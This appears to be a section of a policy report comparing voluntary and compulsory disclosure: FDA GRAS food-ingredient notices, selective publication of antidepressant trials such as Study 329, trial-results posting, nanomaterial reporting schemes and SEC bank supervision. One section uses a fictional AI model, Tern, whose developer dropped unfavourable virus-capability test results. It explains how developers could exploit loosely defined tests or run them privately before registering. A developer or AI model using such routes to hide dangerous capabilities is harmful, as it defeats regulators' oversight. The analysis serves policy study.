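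The "generally recognized as safe" test can be much weaker than it sounds, because the company itself judges whether experts agree. It can cite scientific reviews or convene a panel, whose members may be its own employees or outsiders it pays. According to GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), the FDA had given companies no guidance on conflicts of interest in these panels. An official at one consulting firm that assembled such panels was confident that its experts were independent, but the firm did not ask about their investments. Two food scientists told GAO that few people are qualified to serve and that some members will therefore inevitably have ties to industry.

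### How the voluntary notices work

In the late 1960s, new research raised doubts about cyclamates, a class of sweeteners that the FDA had considered "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS), and the government later banned them. The FDA commissioned a review of the other substances it considered GRAS, and from 1972 it let companies petition it to confirm their own conclusions that a substance was GRAS. Each petition led to a formal rule with public comment, which took a lot of staff time. In 1997 the agency proposed a simpler system of voluntary notices, which it began accepting under an interim policy. It finalised the rule in 2016.

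A company that files a notice sends the FDA its evidence. The agency may reply that it has no questions, or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. The company can also ask the FDA to stop the review, and the agency then confirms by letter that it has stopped. The table combines GAO's figures with the FDA's later count, for human food only. The right-hand column includes the earlier notices.

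| Outcome | Notices filed 1998–2008 | Notices filed 1998–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 211 | 924 |
| Insufficient basis | 16 | 17 |
| Stopped at the company's request | 41 | 203 |
| Still pending when counted | 6 | 90 |
| Total | 274 | 1,234 |

### What happens when a company withdraws

Food manufacturers often prefer ingredients that the FDA has reviewed, and some insist on them, so a "no questions" letter helps a supplier sell its product. A finding of insufficient basis makes the product harder to sell, and the FDA posts it on its website, so a company that expects such a finding has a good reason to stop the review before the FDA issues it.

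Many companies seem to have done so. Between the two counts in the table, the number of stopped reviews rose by 162, while findings of insufficient basis rose by only one. Very likely, more than one of the hundreds of later notices had inadequate evidence. The FDA sometimes encourages withdrawals too. GAO found that when a company did not answer a request for more information, the FDA might eventually ask it to consider withdrawing its notice.

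Some companies withdraw a notice for legitimate reasons, such as needing time to run another study, and in 16 cases before late 2009 a company withdrew a notice and later filed it again. But the published outcome is the same whether a company needed more time or its evidence was falling short, so readers can't tell from it which reason applied.

A company that withdraws from FDA review can still legally rely on its own conclusion and sell the substance, even if the FDA has found its evidence insufficient. If the conclusion is wrong, the substance is an unapproved food additive, and the FDA can send a warning letter or seize the food. But the agency must first discover that the substance is on sale.

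The counts do not show how many companies withdrew a notice and then sold the substance anyway, and those companies had no duty to tell anyone. The FDA evidently thinks this happens, because its 2026 proposal would require companies that report a substance already on sale to identify by number any notice they had withdrawn. Some companies may have abandoned their products, so the 203 stopped reviews cannot all be assumed to be cases of evasion.

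### What the 2010 audit found

There is better evidence that companies sold substances without first filing a notice. An international food company told GAO's auditors that it reached about five GRAS conclusions a year without notifying the FDA, usually for new uses of substances that were already GRAS for other uses. The FDA was receiving only about 25 notices a year from all companies combined. Another company began selling purified stevia, a plant-based sweetener, before it sent the FDA a notice and before the agency had cleared a notice from any other company.

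About 180 companies filed notices from 1998 to 2008. FDA officials did not know, and could not estimate, how many other conclusions these companies had reached or how many companies had never filed. The agency acknowledged that its database, Everything Added to Food in the United States, was incomplete.

Flavourings were a partial exception. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade group, routinely tells the FDA what its expert panel has decided, although it does not file notices. In 2026 the FDA counted 1,740 of the panel's substances that its regulations neither authorised nor prohibited as flavours. The agency knew these substances existed, but had not necessarily reviewed the evidence for them.

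FDA officials told GAO that they were not very worried about the missing substances, because the database covered most ingredients and GRAS substances generally pose little risk. That may well be true of the typical ingredient, but the FDA could not confirm it for substances it had never heard of. Cyclamates were also considered GRAS before the FDA banned them.

The FDA also could not count on noticing harm later. A processed food may contain dozens of ingredients, so a report that someone fell ill after eating it rarely shows which one was responsible. Investigators would find it even harder to identify a substance they did not know was in the food. The agency could not calculate how much of such a substance people were eating across all products, either.

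The auditors looked separately at engineered nanomaterials, which manufacturers make at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres to get new properties (a human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide). Nanoscale salt, for example, has the same chemical structure as ordinary salt, and a manufacturer might use less of it by coating other particles with it. But nanomaterials have more surface area for their weight, which can change how they react with other substances, and they may pass more easily through biological membranes. Evidence that an ingredient is safe in its ordinary form may therefore not apply to its nanoscale form.

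The FDA encouraged companies to consult it before using nanomaterials in food, but did not require them to. Even a company that filed a notice did not have to identify any nanomaterials in its substance. GAO concluded that the agency had "no way of knowing the full extent" to which engineered nanomaterials had entered the food supply as GRAS substances. Canada and the European Union required companies to submit all food ingredients containing engineered nanomaterials to regulators before selling them.

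GAO recommended that the FDA develop a strategy to require every company that reached a GRAS conclusion to provide basic information about it. The FDA generally agreed, with some reservations, but kept notices voluntary when it finalised its rule six years later.

### Why the FDA preferred a voluntary system

The FDA's main objection to compulsory notices was the cost of reviewing them, a position the law firm Venable (2025) traces to 1997. The agency also believed then that it could protect the public by acting against unsafe products already on sale, and it hoped that a process simpler than the old petitions would persuade more companies to notify it.

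The agency was short of staff. It aimed to answer most notices within 180 days, but GAO found that it met this target for 79% of the completed notices filed from 1998 to 2004 and only 44% of those filed from 2005 to 2008. Officials blamed budget limits, other demands on staff and the loss of key people. Compulsory notices would have made the delays worse.

Reviewing old substances would probably take far more staff time than reviewing new ones, judging by the FDA's recent estimates. The FDA expects a compulsory system to bring in about 99 extra notices a year, and assumes that two reviewers would each spend 63 hours on a notice. The total is about 12,500 hours, or a year's work for six full-time employees. If the agency instead had to review a full notice for each of the 2,000 unreported substances in its central estimate, plus the 1,740 flavourings, the work would take one employee about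 226 years at the same rate.

These figures could be much too low, because the FDA assumed that reviewing a notice takes 35% as long as preparing it. But even if each review took three times as long as the FDA assumed, reviewing the new notices would take about 18 employees. The agency could also require notices without reviewing every one in depth. From a short notice giving a substance's name and uses, investigators could at least learn what was in the food, and GAO had asked for little more than that.

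A more basic problem with relying on action after sale, which the FDA now acknowledges, is that the agency may learn it needs to act against an unsafe additive "only after a public health concern emerges". The FDA says some substances sold as GRAS have been involved in harmful reactions, and that it later decided their uses were not GRAS.

### The August 2026 proposal

On 10 August 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced a proposed rule that would make notices compulsory. HHS says manufacturers would have to notify the FDA whenever they conclude that a substance added to human or animal food is GRAS. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) explains that the requirement would also apply to importers and to substances in food packaging. The rule would make exceptions, mainly for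 uses that the FDA has already reviewed or covered in a regulation.

Companies could use a simpler process for substances already on the market when the rule takes effect. They would have one year to send the FDA the substance's name, the foods that contain it, the amounts, and proof that it was already on sale, but they would not have to send safety data. The FDA would publish the information without necessarily having reviewed the substance. The agency expects about 6,740 of these submissions, because several companies may report the same substance, and estimates that checking and posting them would cost about $23 million.

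Companies would have to file full notices for new substances and new uses, starting 18 months after the rule takes effect. The FDA would check within 45 days that a notice was complete, and would then generally have 180 days to respond. It could extend this period twice, by 90 days each time.

Companies would not have to wait for the FDA's answer before selling a substance, and could even start selling it before filing a notice. An official said on a press call that the rule "does not establish a pre-market review program", according to Food Politics' *GRAS reporters call transcript*. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026) notes that the proposal sets no deadline for filing once sales have begun. Failing to file would not automatically make the food illegal, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which substances to investigate.

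The public originally had until 9 December to comment on the proposed rule. That day, Beach (2026) reported in *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* that the FDA had extended the deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time. Notices are still voluntary.

### Can the FDA require notices?

Opponents of the rule can cite the FDA's own statement from 2016, when it declined to require even basic information about GRAS conclusions, saying it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so. Beveridge & Diamond add that Congress created a mandatory notice system for food-contact materials in 1997 but not for GRAS substances, and has not passed later bills that would have created one for them.

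The FDA now argues that it has implied authority to require companies to tell it which substances they have judged to be GRAS. It must identify food additives that need approval, and these may include substances that companies wrongly consider GRAS. The agency cannot easily find these mistakes if it does not know what companies have decided. It therefore relies partly on a section of the food law that allows regulations for "efficient enforcement".

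In 2021, a federal court upheld the FDA's decision to keep notices voluntary, which the Center for Food Safety had challenged. The court agreed that the law did not say whether notices must be compulsory, but it identified the efficient-enforcement section as a possible source of authority to require them. This helps the FDA, although Latham & Watkins warns that courts may still examine whether the agency has adequately explained its change of position and considered the companies that relied on the old one.

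The proposal is easier to defend legally because companies could still sell ingredients without approval. If the FDA required them to wait for approval, it would come much closer to abolishing an exemption that Congress wrote into the law. HHS has said it wants to work with Congress to close the loophole completely.

### What the FDA would learn

If companies complied, the FDA would finally have a reasonably complete list of the GRAS substances in American food. It could look up an ingredient during an investigation and better estimate how much of it people eat. For new substances, it would also receive a safety case that its scientists could question.

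For older substances, the agency would know what companies were selling but not why they thought it was safe. It could ask questions or demand a full notice, but it would have to choose which of several thousand submissions to pursue. A company with a product almost ready to launch would also have a reason to start selling it before the rule took effect, since it would then not have to send safety data initially.

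A company could also still withdraw its notice. It would meet its legal duty once the FDA accepted the notice as complete, before the scientific review began. It could apparently then ask the agency to stop the review, and keep selling the substance. The FDA would at least know about the product and could investigate it.

The proposal would have the least effect on companies that ignored it. The FDA could prioritise a substance for investigation because the company had failed to report it, but only if the agency found out about the substance some other way. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step forward but criticised its lack of clear enforcement and the gap it leaves for chemicals already in food. The group was urging New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make manufacturers disclose the safety evidence for GRAS substances that had bypassed the FDA's review.

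## Did compulsory review stop drug companies from withholding results?

Compulsory review has made it hard for drug companies to hide failed trials from the FDA, but for decades it did little to stop them from hiding them from doctors and patients. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the agency that the drug is safe and effective, and must submit patient-level data along with its own analysis. But it could still leave a failed trial out of the medical journals, or publish it as a success.

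### The elixir that changed the law

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that would appeal to children. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, published in The Scientist, reports that the company's laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance. More than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking the product, which was called Elixir Sulfanilamide.

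The FDA had no authority over the safety of drugs, so it seized Massengill's product for being mislabeled. The word "elixir" was reserved for drugs containing ethanol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, which may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

A stronger drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths helped get it passed. The law, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, describes how the FDA went from mostly confiscating bad drugs to increasingly evaluating new ones.

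In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe.

### What the FDA receives and what the company controls

A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application and submit a *protocol* that fixes in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, it must report the results by the planned method and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) argue in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that this prevents a company from picking out its favourable results afterwards. Turner had worked as an FDA medical reviewer.

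The FDA knows far more about a new drug than it knew about engineered crops, for which it read companies' summaries. But it still depends on companies to be honest about what they know. Eli Lilly, for example, failed to disclose overseas deaths linked to its drug Oraflex.

The company also designs and runs the trials, although it agrees the main methods with the FDA. It proposes which patients to include, how long to treat them, and what to compare the drug with. If it chooses a placebo, an inactive pill, the trial can show that the drug works but not that it works better than an older treatment. If it chooses an older drug, the dose can affect which drug looks better. In one trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, the company gave a comparison group high doses of an older drug, imipramine. About a third of that group stopped treatment early because of side effects, compared with 14% of those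 on paroxetine. Paroxetine might have compared less well with a lower dose of imipramine.

Even a well-designed trial can be too short or small to reveal a danger. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Turner and colleagues mention Vioxx as a reported case of selective publication of safety results, so the limits of the early trials may not fully explain the delay in finding the danger.

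### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

To find out how well medical journals reflected the evidence, Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer whether one existed.

The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug beat the placebo on the main measure in the protocol. The researchers labelled a trial questionable if the drug failed on that measure but succeeded on several others, or if the trial gave no clear answer.

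| FDA's reading of the trial | Article matched the FDA's reading | Article presented the trial as positive, contrary to the FDA | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

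Eleven of the articles highlighted a favourable result on a measure other than the trial's planned main one. Nine of them left out the result on the planned measure, and the other two gave it less prominence. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure, and a trial includes ten unrelated measures, the chance that the drug looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that chooses its main measure after seeing the data can therefore often report a favourable result for a drug that doesn't work.

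The journals also overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. Turner's group measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely patients' scores vary. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, those averages equal benefits of 3.3 and 2.5 points.

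Each drug beat the placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so these figures do not show that the FDA was wrong to approve the drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if its results appeared only in an article covering several trials, so some of the 23 missing results were technically public.

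The researchers could count the missing trials only because the FDA held the complete set. An outsider cannot tell from the journals alone whether a trial was hidden or never took place. But the FDA's reviews were not all easy to get. Those of the four newest drugs were on its website, while for the other eight the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

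### Study 329

Paroxetine, sold as Paxil, was one of the 12 drugs. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), also tested it on adolescents. Study 329 began in 1994 and enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. They took paroxetine, imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol's two main measures were the change in each patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and the proportion of patients who improved by a set amount. The planners considered a difference of 4 points on the scale large enough to matter.

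In 2001 Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported in a leading child psychiatry journal that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. But neither main measure had shown a significant benefit, and the only significant results came from four measures that were not in the protocol. The company said in an internal report that it had chosen these measures about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. Researchers later asked GSK repeatedly for a document from that time confirming this, but never got one.

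*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA officer who reviewed the study in 2002 called it "a failed trial". The company's marketing had described it as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. Doshi cites an estimate from New York's attorney general that they wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. The FDA's correct assessment did not protect patients whose doctors believed the article.

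New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, accusing it of suppressing and misreporting trial data. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of ghostwriting in medicine, draws on documents released in a legal case over the marketing of paroxetine to adolescents. The documents show that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the 2001 article from a summary of the drug company's report, with limited input from the named authors. The article thanked her for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents. The named authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

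In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading article. It later told researchers that it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading".

Those researchers published their own analysis of the trial, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), which followed the original protocol. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was much smaller than the 4 points the planners had wanted, and could easily have arisen by chance. The new efficacy figures for the eight weeks of treatment matched those in SmithKline Beecham's internal report, so the company had done that part of the analysis correctly. The choice of which results to emphasise had misled the journal's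 readers.

The internal report was less reliable on harms. The protocol had not specified how to classify side effects, and the company's system put suicidal events under "emotional lability". To see what doctors had originally written, Le Noury's group negotiated access to about 77,000 pages of patient records. GSK provided them only through a remote computer system, which was so slow that effectively one person did the reading. The group managed to review 93 patients' records. Those of the paroxetine patients contained 23 side effects missing from the company's listings, 12 of them psychiatric. Jon Jureidini, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that 11 patients on paroxetine had engaged in suicidal or self-harming behaviour, compared with one on the placebo.

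The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them had testified against GSK in cases about paroxetine and that a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse the company's documents. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the records they reviewed, and they did not run statistical tests on the harms. But they made their data public so that others could check their work, and the FDA officer had reached the same conclusion about efficacy 13 years earlier.

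The journal attached its first warning to the 2001 article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal had still not finished its own review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported the ruling.

### Did journals become more honest?

Journals now give a more accurate picture of antidepressant trials than they did in 2008. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). The FDA considered 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly revised count.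 They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefits half as much as those of the older drugs.

Five of the eight trials that journals omitted or misreported were of a single drug, vilazodone. The FDA approved it in 2011 despite having five negative trials in its files, along with two positive ones. The FDA had all seven results because of compulsory review, but a doctor could read about only the two successes in journals and would have had to look through the FDA's documents to learn of the five failures.

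Public registration may partly explain the improvement, because it reveals that a trial exists before anyone knows its result. In 2004 leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months of the following year. In the 2022 paper's list, 22 of the 30 trials have a public registry number, and results from all 22 reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number remained unpublished. Some of those may have been older trials, however, and lawsuits and bad publicity had also given companies reasons to change.

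Negative drug trials may still be published as positive. Kennedy (2026) argues in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal published a trial of a newer antidepressant as clearly positive although the FDA had judged it negative.

### The legal duty to post results

Congress made public reporting compulsory in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Companies and researchers must register many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, and post the results there whether or not a journal publishes them. Results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, although the FDA allows some delays, such as when a company is applying for approval. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the first small tests in people. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford University project that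 tracks compliance, the requirement effectively applied to all trials due to report after January 2018.

Many trials still have no posted results. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had posted nothing. That share excludes trials that posted their results years late. Fewer trials meet the deadline. A summary by the software company IntuitionLabs cites one study in which 40.9% of trials reported within a year and another in which 13.4% did. In Europe, only 48% of results appeared within the legal time limit, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*. The European Medicines Agency is planning enforcement.

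The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, so a year's delay could in principle cost more than $3.6 million. It must first send a notice of noncompliance and allow 30 days for a correction. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices and penalties listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In their 2022 update, Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have sought more than $5 billion in fines but had not imposed them.

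On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers, asking for "voluntary compliance" even though the law was already compulsory. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

Not all the missing results are evidence of concealment. Two of the eight notices went to individual doctors, and some of the overdue trials had public funding. Lawyers interviewed for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said that researchers often do not know about the duty or forget the deadline. But the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The overall rate does not separate favourable results from unfavourable ones, so it cannot show how much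 each explanation matters.

Companies do better when the FDA asks for a specific study of a drug. It often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* describes a July 2026 paper that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined, and that most of the results were public.

The law requires companies both to show the FDA their trial data and to post results for the public. Companies take the first duty more seriously, probably in large part because the consequences differ. A company that refuses to show the FDA its data cannot sell its drug, but one that fails to post results will most likely receive a reminder.

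### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Rules like those for drugs would have helped with Tern, the fictional AI model whose company called the third round of virus tests faulty and left it out of its conclusion. To sell Tern, the company would have had to file a plan before testing and give the agency the records of all three rounds. The agency's own staff could then have judged whether the third round was faulty.

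But those rules depend on agreement about what to measure, which AI testing largely lacks. Study 329 had a standard depression scale, a placebo group, and a difference in scores that its planners considered meaningful. A trial of Tern could compare novices who use the model with novices who don't, but experts would have to decide whether the novices without it may search the web, which laboratory tasks stand in for making a virus, and how much improvement counts as dangerous. A company can exploit each of these choices, and an agency with the raw data would have no agreed standard to hold the company to.

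In Study 329, independent researchers reproduced the company's internal figures for depression scores, a measure the protocol had set in advance. But the protocol left open how to classify suicidal behaviour, and the researchers and the company described the same patients very differently. Most tests for dangerous AI abilities are closer to the classification of suicidal behaviour than to the depression scores.

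AI tests are also much easier to run in private. A drug trial needs patients, clinics and ethical approval, so many people outside the company know about it. An AI developer can run a new test in an afternoon on its own computers, and may run thousands while building a model. An agency could not sensibly require a protocol for every one. If it required them only for the important tests, a company could run a test privately first and register it once it expected to pass. The results would also go out of date sooner, because a developer may update its model every few months, whereas a paroxetine tablet stays the same after approval.

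An AI test is easier to repeat than a drug trial. The FDA can reanalyse a company's data, but repeating Study 329 would mean giving another 275 depressed teenagers a drug or a placebo. A government with a copy of Tern could rerun the disputed third round itself, with web access switched on, instead of deciding from the company's records whether the first attempt was faulty.

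## What happened when other industries were asked to report voluntarily?

A drug company cannot sell a drug if it withholds the trial data from the FDA. Governments had much less leverage over nanomaterial makers, investment banks and synthetic DNA suppliers, so they asked for voluntary cooperation. Few nanomaterial companies responded. Five large investment banks all agreed to supervision, but by the end of 2008 each had failed, been sold or become a bank holding company. Nobody knows how many DNA suppliers screen their orders.

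### Britain's nanomaterials scheme

Britain's environment department, Defra (2006), wrote that there was "very little evidence" about the risks of engineered nanomaterials, which are tiny particles, and that this made it hard to tell whether existing rules were adequate. From September 2006 to September 2008, it invited companies and researchers to send in what they knew about the physical and toxic properties of their materials.

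When the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launched its voluntary reporting scheme, the minister responsible called it "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved" (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By April 2007 the department had received six submissions, and it had contacted companies directly and believed more were on the way (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine, with none in the latest quarter, and the government was paying for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies it had hoped to hear from (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The department's next quarterly update put the total at 11, nine from industry and two from universities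 (EPA, 2009, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report*).

### The American version

The US EPA tried much harder. Companies had to notify it before making a new chemical, but the agency didn't count a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as new if the molecules were the same. A company could therefore start making nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, without notifying the agency.

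In January 2008 the EPA launched a voluntary programme with two parts. In the basic part, companies would send the information they already had on a material's properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions. In the in-depth part, they would help pay for new tests. The agency wrote to, phoned or met more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

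Sixteen companies and trade associations had reported by the six-month deadline. By December, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the in-depth testing. Most participants described their materials and how they used them, but very few sent studies of the materials' toxicity or what happens to them in the environment. The EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

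The agency also estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. It had no list of its own, so it used a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and a think tank's inventory of consumer products. From these, it identified about 91 existing chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of them, and for 13 of those, companies had reported only research materials, not commercial ones.

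The 90% figure is rough. The catalogue did not separate research materials from commercial ones, and both sources included some products outside the EPA's chemicals law, such as cosmetics. But the inventory would usually miss products whose makers did not advertise their nanomaterials. The true share could be well above or below 90%, but the programme was a poor census unless the share was very far below that.

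The EPA still called the programme a success so far. It had a better idea of what companies were developing, and the submissions included 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing project had chosen as representative. They also helped the agency identify several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials, which gave other companies a reason not to volunteer. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) was more critical, pointing out that the submissions covered under a tenth of more than 1,000 materials.

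### What replaced the nanomaterial schemes

The EPA said in its interim report that it would consider mandatory reporting, and it adopted a rule in 2017. Companies that made or processed nanoscale forms of existing chemicals had to file a one-time report on what they were making, how much, and what they knew about exposure and health effects. They did not have to run new tests, so the rule addressed the unreported materials but not the missing toxicity studies.

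France made reporting mandatory in 2013. Anyone who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year had to declare it, and companies filed more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. That number is not directly comparable with Britain's 11 submissions or the EPA's 123 materials, because a manufacturer and several distributors may all declare the same substance each year. But the gap is far too large for double counting to explain, and it suggests that most companies had substances to report but had not done so because reporting was voluntary.

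### Five investment banks choose a supervisor

Until 2004, no American agency supervised the largest investment banks as whole companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no legal authority over the parent companies.

Under the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, a bank's parent company could agree to supervision of the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to calculate its capital requirement, which everyone expected to lower it. The European Union also threatened to restrict the European business of any group that had no supervisor at home. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. Coffee, a law professor, complained to the Senate that the programme let the banks determine their own capital adequacy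 (Coffee, 2009).

The banks had to report their capital every month, let the SEC inspect their books, and hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured loans. The SEC therefore arguably had better access than CAISI has, but it had few people to use it. When the programme ended it had about 21 staff, ten of whom monitored the firms.

In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and within days it had to sell itself to JP Morgan with government support. It had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2008), in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, found that SEC staff had known about many of the firm's weaknesses:

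- Its holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and exceeded its own internal limits.
- It had borrowed heavily. (A firm with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own capital loses all of that capital if the assets fall by just 3.3%.)
- Its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and had not updated their models as the market changed.

SEC staff did not make Bear Stearns reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing, and missed chances to press it on risk management. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before finishing its inspections. The auditors said they had not shown that these failings caused the collapse.

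### Was voluntariness the problem?

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the agency's voluntary supervision programme for investment banks in September 2008, saying that recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (Cox, 2008), he said that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme's perceived mandate, and he attributed the auditors' main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority.

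This explanation was convenient for Cox, who headed an agency whose staff had noticed the warning signs and not acted on them. It also doesn't fit well with what his staff told the auditors, which was that they had always believed they could direct a firm to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. If they were right, the SEC had the power it needed over Bear Stearns and chose not to use it. Cox's argument is stronger if the staff held back for fear that a firm would leave, but the auditors' main findings include no example of this.

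Mary Schapiro, who succeeded Cox, instead attributed the programme's failure to its managers' belief that regulators should not substitute their own views for a bank's business judgement, as long as the bank met the capital rules and followed its internal controls. A compulsory programme run on the same belief might have done no better.

Lehman Brothers is a better example of what a supervisor can miss by relying on a company's figures. Like other banks, Lehman often raised cash by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back soon afterwards. Accountants normally treat such a deal as a loan, so the securities stay on the balance sheet. Lehman recorded some of these deals, which it called Repo 105, as sales. It did this at the end of reporting periods and used the cash to pay down debt, which made its borrowing look smaller. If a bank with $300 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital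 removes $50 billion of assets this way, its ratio of assets to capital falls from 30 to 25, even though it must soon buy the securities back.

Lehman moved tens of billions of dollars off its balance sheet this way. Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report* that the SEC did not know because it relied on figures from the bank's management and outside auditors and did not audit the balance sheet itself. She added that the programme's staff seemed to have been too trusting about Lehman's reserves of ready cash. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

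The SEC's staff defended themselves by pointing out that the crisis also brought down institutions under compulsory supervision. The bank IndyMac had failed, and the government had rescued the insurer AIG and guaranteed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The staff compared themselves to engineers who had built a ten-foot levee where the international standard called for eight feet, and then faced a fifteen-foot surge. They also objected that the auditors had never interviewed the division's senior managers.

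This defence is partly right. Cox wrote that risk models throughout American banking had left out a mortgage collapse on that scale, so a law making supervision compulsory would not have fixed the models. Born (2013), a member of the official inquiry into the crisis, likewise blamed failures of regulation and supervision across the financial sector. Some banks under compulsory supervision also failed, but that does not show that voluntary supervision was just as good. The fate of the SEC's five firms does not show that it was worse either, because they lacked the ordinary banks' access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

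The SEC also had problems with mandatory reporting. A separate programme required certain broker-dealers to file information about risks in their wider corporate groups. Nearly a third of them had not filed, and the SEC had not enforced the requirement. Its staff examined in depth the filings of only six of the 146 firms that did file.

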